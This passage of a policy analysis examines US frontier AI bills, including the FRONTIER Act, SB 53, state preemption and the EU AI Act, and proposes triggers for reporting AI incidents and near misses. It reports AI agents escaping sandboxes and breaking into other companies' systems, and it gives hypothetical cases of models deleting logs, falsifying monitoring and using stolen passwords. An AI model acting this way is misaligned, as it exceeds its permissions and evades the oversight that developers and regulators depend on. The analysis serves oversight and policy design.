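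This is close to what critics of weak first laws feared. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Some conservatives also objected to overriding the states. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, arguing that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

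#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan made changes in both directions when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer choose all their own standards. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

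If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only if the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The penalty would keep growing until the company obeyed, unlike a state court penalty capped at $1 million.

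The summary's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. If the bill's full text defines it the same way, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The bill also shortened the June draft's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the two versions.

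The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, but they could not impose their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. California could therefore lose much of AB 1, though it isn't clear whether the clause would also cover the emergency orders.

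The bill could limit federal power as well. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the 90-day limit or the definition of "imminent" proved too strict, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June version but now supports the bill, according to Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. On whistleblowers, the federal bill would do less than SB 53, which has protections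 for them but is the weakest of the state laws on most other points.

#### The Senate draft and the November revisions

In September, senators were discussing even stronger powers. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

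They also disagreed about who should test the models. The choice matters because a mandatory test can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

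On November 19, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act. The revisions would require developers to report near misses, allow officials to issue corrective orders, and let states keep stronger laws. The last change would make the federal law a minimum for states instead of a maximum.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted AI law as of June 16, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

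### When would a state accept a federal rule instead?

States can also choose to defer to federal rules. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that tells the state it will follow the federal rule then files only one set of reports, but breaking that rule violates California law, so the state can still punish a developer that fails to file.

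Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must include audits. A federal copy of SB 53 would not meet that condition, but the FRONTIER Act might, because it includes yearly audits.

These clauses give developers a reason to support federal rules at least as strong as the states'. Each stronger state law raises the standard a federal rule has to meet. But Congress can still override the state laws without offering an equivalent.

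If Congress ended the states' duties before the federal ones were working, regulators could receive less information than they do now. The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days to write several of its most important rules, but CISA missed its deadline for cyber-incident rules by more than a year. Congress could avoid a gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

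### How much did the first laws cause?

SB 53's influence is easiest to see in the June draft, because Obernolte and Trahan published it before the Hugging Face break-in and the elections. The $500 million threshold and the public safety frameworks closely match California's law, but California was not the only source. Biden's order had already used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and leading developers had agreed to write safety frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The audits probably owe more to Illinois, whose legislature had just passed its bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

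Mythos explains the Trump administration's new interest in testing better than SB 53 does. The administration had opposed state safety laws for months without adopting their ideas, and it began to consider reviewing models before release only after Anthropic showed what Mythos could do. SB 53 has no provision for government testing that the White House could have copied.

The July break-in probably shaped the content of later proposals most in California, where OpenAI's request and AB 1 both respond directly to the kind of incident that SB 53 missed. Its effect in Congress is harder to isolate. When the FRONTIER Act came out, Representative Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, cited an AI system that had broken out of its testing environment "just this week" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026). But the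 sponsors had been revising the bill since June, and they could hardly have designed its system of licensed verifiers in a few days. New York and Illinois had chosen their 72-hour deadlines before the break-in.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, which may explain why Trahan could offer to keep stronger state laws. But the interest in binding powers predates the elections, since senators from both parties were discussing a power to block models in September. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few races but that strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign any such legislation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

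SB 53 therefore seems to have influenced the wording of later proposals more than the demand for them. This influence is still useful because, under Kingdon's theory, a crisis produces a law only if somebody has a workable proposal ready. But the strongest powers now under discussion, such as the power to block a release, resemble SB 1047 more than SB 53.

The claim that a weak law satisfies demand for a stronger one has not been fairly tested. Campaigners and legislators stayed interested after SB 53 passed, but the break-in came less than seven months after the law took effect, so nobody can tell whether they would have asked for more if the break-in had not happened.

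It's also doubtful that a stronger law could have been enacted in 2025. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. Without SB 53, California would probably have had no frontier safety law when the agents escaped.

Preemption is the most serious remaining way the first laws could hinder stronger ones. So far, though, those laws have done more to increase the federal oversight offered in exchange for preemption. The 2025 moratorium offered states almost nothing in return for giving up their powers, while the FRONTIER Act offers audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Whether that would be a good exchange depends on how willing a federal official would be to use those orders against a leading American company, and on whether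 California could still act if the official refused.

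## How should a reporting law be written so that the regulator learns from it?

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act would make near misses reportable nationwide. Broader reporting requirements would bring in more reports, but to learn from them, a regulator must also be able to question the company, understand its answers and update the rules.

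### What should trigger a report?

A law can require a report when a model causes harm, nearly causes harm, or shows an ability its developer did not expect.

Harm is the easiest of these to recognize, but officials would probably hear about a disaster anyway. The developer may also see the dangerous event without seeing the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a model that helps someone with a weapon and a thief who copies a model's weights. In both cases, any injuries would happen later, outside the developer's systems.

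Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even one case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar list for AI, covering help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They also want theft and loss of control to be reportable when nobody is hurt.

Surprising abilities are harder to define, because a test result is surprising only relative to what the developer expected. A law could make developers write down their expectations before testing and report results that go well beyond them. A developer might try to avoid reporting by predicting every dangerous ability, but officials could then ask why it expected them.

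One of SB 53's reporting triggers can be met without any harm, but it requires both deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer often can't establish either on the first day. To decide whether an agent was deceptive, the developer has to study its logs to work out what it was doing. To judge the risk, the developer has to know how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the same thing could happen again.

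Under SB 53, a company that has not investigated an incident can honestly say it doesn't know whether it must report it, and officials lack the facts to disagree. An incident report is supposed to supply those facts. Public health rules avoid this problem by having doctors report suspected cases of some diseases before a laboratory confirms them. An AI law could likewise base the duty to report on facts that engineers can see immediately, such as an agent entering a computer without permission or altering a log. Investigators could decide later whether the agent's action was deceptive.

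Small events can also reveal a serious problem when officials look at them together. European financial rules require firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no such requirement in SB 53, which treats each incident separately.

### How aviation collects near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

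The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in April 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Experienced analysts read them and sometimes call the reporter for details. They then remove the names, warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

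The FAA does not use these reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a person who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and their first in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

Unlike pilots, AI developers are so few that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. An AI version of NASA's reporting system would therefore work better if individual engineers could report too, protected from retaliation by their employers. A pilot can report an ordinary mistake to NASA, whereas SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only more serious concerns.

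The reports NASA receives are good evidence that a problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is, because reporting is mostly voluntary and several people may describe the same event. A rise in reports about altitude mistakes could mean more mistakes, more flights, or more pilots who know that reporting can protect them from penalties.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in public databases of AI incidents. Counts depend on how often systems fail, how much people use them, and how many failures get reported. Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile.

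Frontier developers could report a similar measure of use, such as the number of test runs or hours of agent activity. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs. The sample is small, but the count is easier to interpret than OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control, because the number of tests OpenAI ran is not public.

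### The case against a wide trigger

A wide trigger could bury important reports under trivial ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies' staff already sort through large numbers of automated alerts. If developers forwarded every alert, a small state office would soon fall behind. Safety engineers would also spend time on paperwork, sometimes in the middle of an emergency.

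Some supporters of SB 53 see its modest scope as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". That principle is a good reason to avoid detailed safety rules for dangers nobody has observed. It is a weaker objection to requiring near-miss reports, since a near miss is an observed event that can demonstrate a risk.

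The most serious objection to a reporting law is that companies that look for problems will have more to report. If reports bring bad publicity or lawsuits, managers have a reason to test less and keep fewer logs. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies can't benefit from looking less carefully. A law could also limit penalties for events that a company reports promptly, as aviation does, and keep full penalties for concealment.

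The volume of reports should be manageable if the law covers only frontier developers. Arnold and Llerena would use a wide trigger for short reports and a narrow one for more burdensome disclosures.

### Models used inside the company

A law that requires reports only once a model is released to the public would miss internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But reports on unreleased models can contain trade secrets, and constant reporting could slow ordinary research.

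Regular summaries are a reasonable compromise for most of this information. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that they also avoid pushing companies to rush their assessments just before a release. The three states already require such summaries. A law could also require companies to run a few basic tests and to report the number of escapes and other near misses since the last summary. Companies would still have to report serious incidents immediately.

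### First notice, full report and follow-up questions

A company's priority in the first hours of an incident should be containing it. Arnold and Llerena propose that if writing a full report immediately would interfere with this, the law could require only a simple notice, with the full report due after the incident or when officials ask for it. Early notices will often be wrong, so companies should be able to correct them without penalty.

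The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a staged system of this kind. Signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident, then updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires no such updates.

No one can write a reporting form that covers every useful question, so a regulator needs the power to demand answers, preserve evidence and interview staff. Using this power can be expensive, and companies may answer through lawyers who disclose as little as possible. But officials need to use it only for the few incidents that seem important, so it costs less than demanding a long report about every event.

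### Who should see the reports?

Companies are more likely to be candid in confidential reports, but publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Arnold and Llerena point out that researchers, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, publicly asked many of the best questions about the break-in. A law could keep the full report confidential and require a public summary after the company has fixed the problem. If the incident reveals a flaw in widely used software, the agency should be able to warn other companies immediately.

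Reports also have to reach people who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict officials from sharing assessments of internal models, even though the federal government would usually lead on national security. They also recommend sharing selected information with close allies. The EU AI Act allows such exchanges if the other country signs a confidentiality agreement. Every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, so agencies could share technical findings more widely than trade secrets.

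### Staff, funding and updates

An agency needs people who can tell a minor software fault from evidence of a dangerous new ability. Few people have this skill, and AI companies want to hire them too. *Trust but Verify* lists the triage of incident reports among California's important early choices. Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since joined Cal OES, while Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic. Developer fees like New York's can pay for staff without a yearly budget fight, but they don't guarantee that an agency can match the companies' salaries.

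Lawmakers can't foresee which incidents will matter most in two years. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to revise what companies must report. They expect some kinds of events to become less useful to report once officials understand them, so agencies should be able to remove requirements as well as add them. Limiting the power to reporting would reassure companies that the agency could not use it to write safety standards, and would make the power easier to defend in court.

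### The EU AI Act

The European Union set its regulator's powers without waiting to learn from reports which ones were needed. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's limit for one violation.

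The EU's reporting trigger is wider than SB 53's in some respects. A single death counts as a serious incident, as does serious harm to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the trigger generally requires harm, and developers and critics disagree about less serious events. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI sent to the EU although the Act may not have required it. Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI.

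The EU has an advantage because its AI Office can ask questions even when no report is due. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

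By December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The EU has therefore used its information powers quickly, but it has not yet used the binding ones on these incidents.

The EU regulator may also lack authority over models used internally. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers dispute whether it covers models that escape during testing. California's quarterly summaries more clearly cover models used internally. The EU regulator also has limited capacity, as its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

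American lawmakers could still copy the EU's timetable by including stronger powers in a first law and having them start on a fixed later date. The regulator would then have time to learn, and lawmakers would not need to pass a second law.

### How common are complete reporting duties?

Few other governments have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 27 of their 105 records on incident reporting were operative provisions that impose or recommend some kind of reporting, and these include parts of an unpassed Brazilian bill. The other 78 recorded that a rule was absent. Because these figures count records rather than laws, they don't show what share of countries has a reporting law.

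To be enforceable, a reporting duty must specify who receives the report, what event triggers it, when it is due and what the consequence is for not reporting. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU for AI developers to report serious incidents.

Nothing in the sample creates a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's voluntary code mentions near misses but lets the developer judge whether one is important enough to report. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial companies are stricter, calling for a report whenever an incident that could threaten the wider financial system may occur. Legislators who want a near-miss rule for AI therefore have few working examples to copy.

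### An illustrative trigger

A near-miss trigger based on observable facts might read as follows:

> A frontier developer must notify the office within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect that (a) someone accessed or copied a frontier model's weights without permission, (b) a frontier model entered a computer system or account that it had no permission to use, or (c) a frontier model disabled, evaded or falsified the monitoring of its activity. This duty applies whether or not the event caused harm, and whether the model was in testing, internal use or public use. The developer may instead record an event in its quarterly summary if a written test plan described the behaviour beforehand and the model stayed inside the test environment.

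Three invented events show how this would work:

| Event | SB 53 | Draft trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown account downloads a huge file from a server that holds a model's weights. Nobody is hurt. | No report | Notice within 72 hours |
| Researchers test whether a model will delete its own logs. It does, inside the sandbox. | No report | Quarterly summary |
| A customer's coding agent finds a colleague's password and uses it to open a file. Nothing is damaged. | No report | Notice within 72 hours, if the developer learns of it |

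The suspected theft is the strongest argument for the draft. The developer might need weeks to find out what was in the file, but officials could start helping at once. If the suspected theft turned out to be a routine backup, the developer could withdraw the notice.

The exception needs a written plan because, without one, a company could claim after a case like the log test that it had meant to provoke the behaviour. If the model in that test had also broken into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did, the exception would not apply.

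The password case shows that the draft is too broad. Coding agents might do this thousands of times a month, and separate notices would overwhelm the agency. It could let developers report such events as a quarterly total with a few detailed examples, and require immediate notice only when an agent enters another organization's system or gains control of an important one. The agency could make that change quickly only if the law let it revise the trigger.
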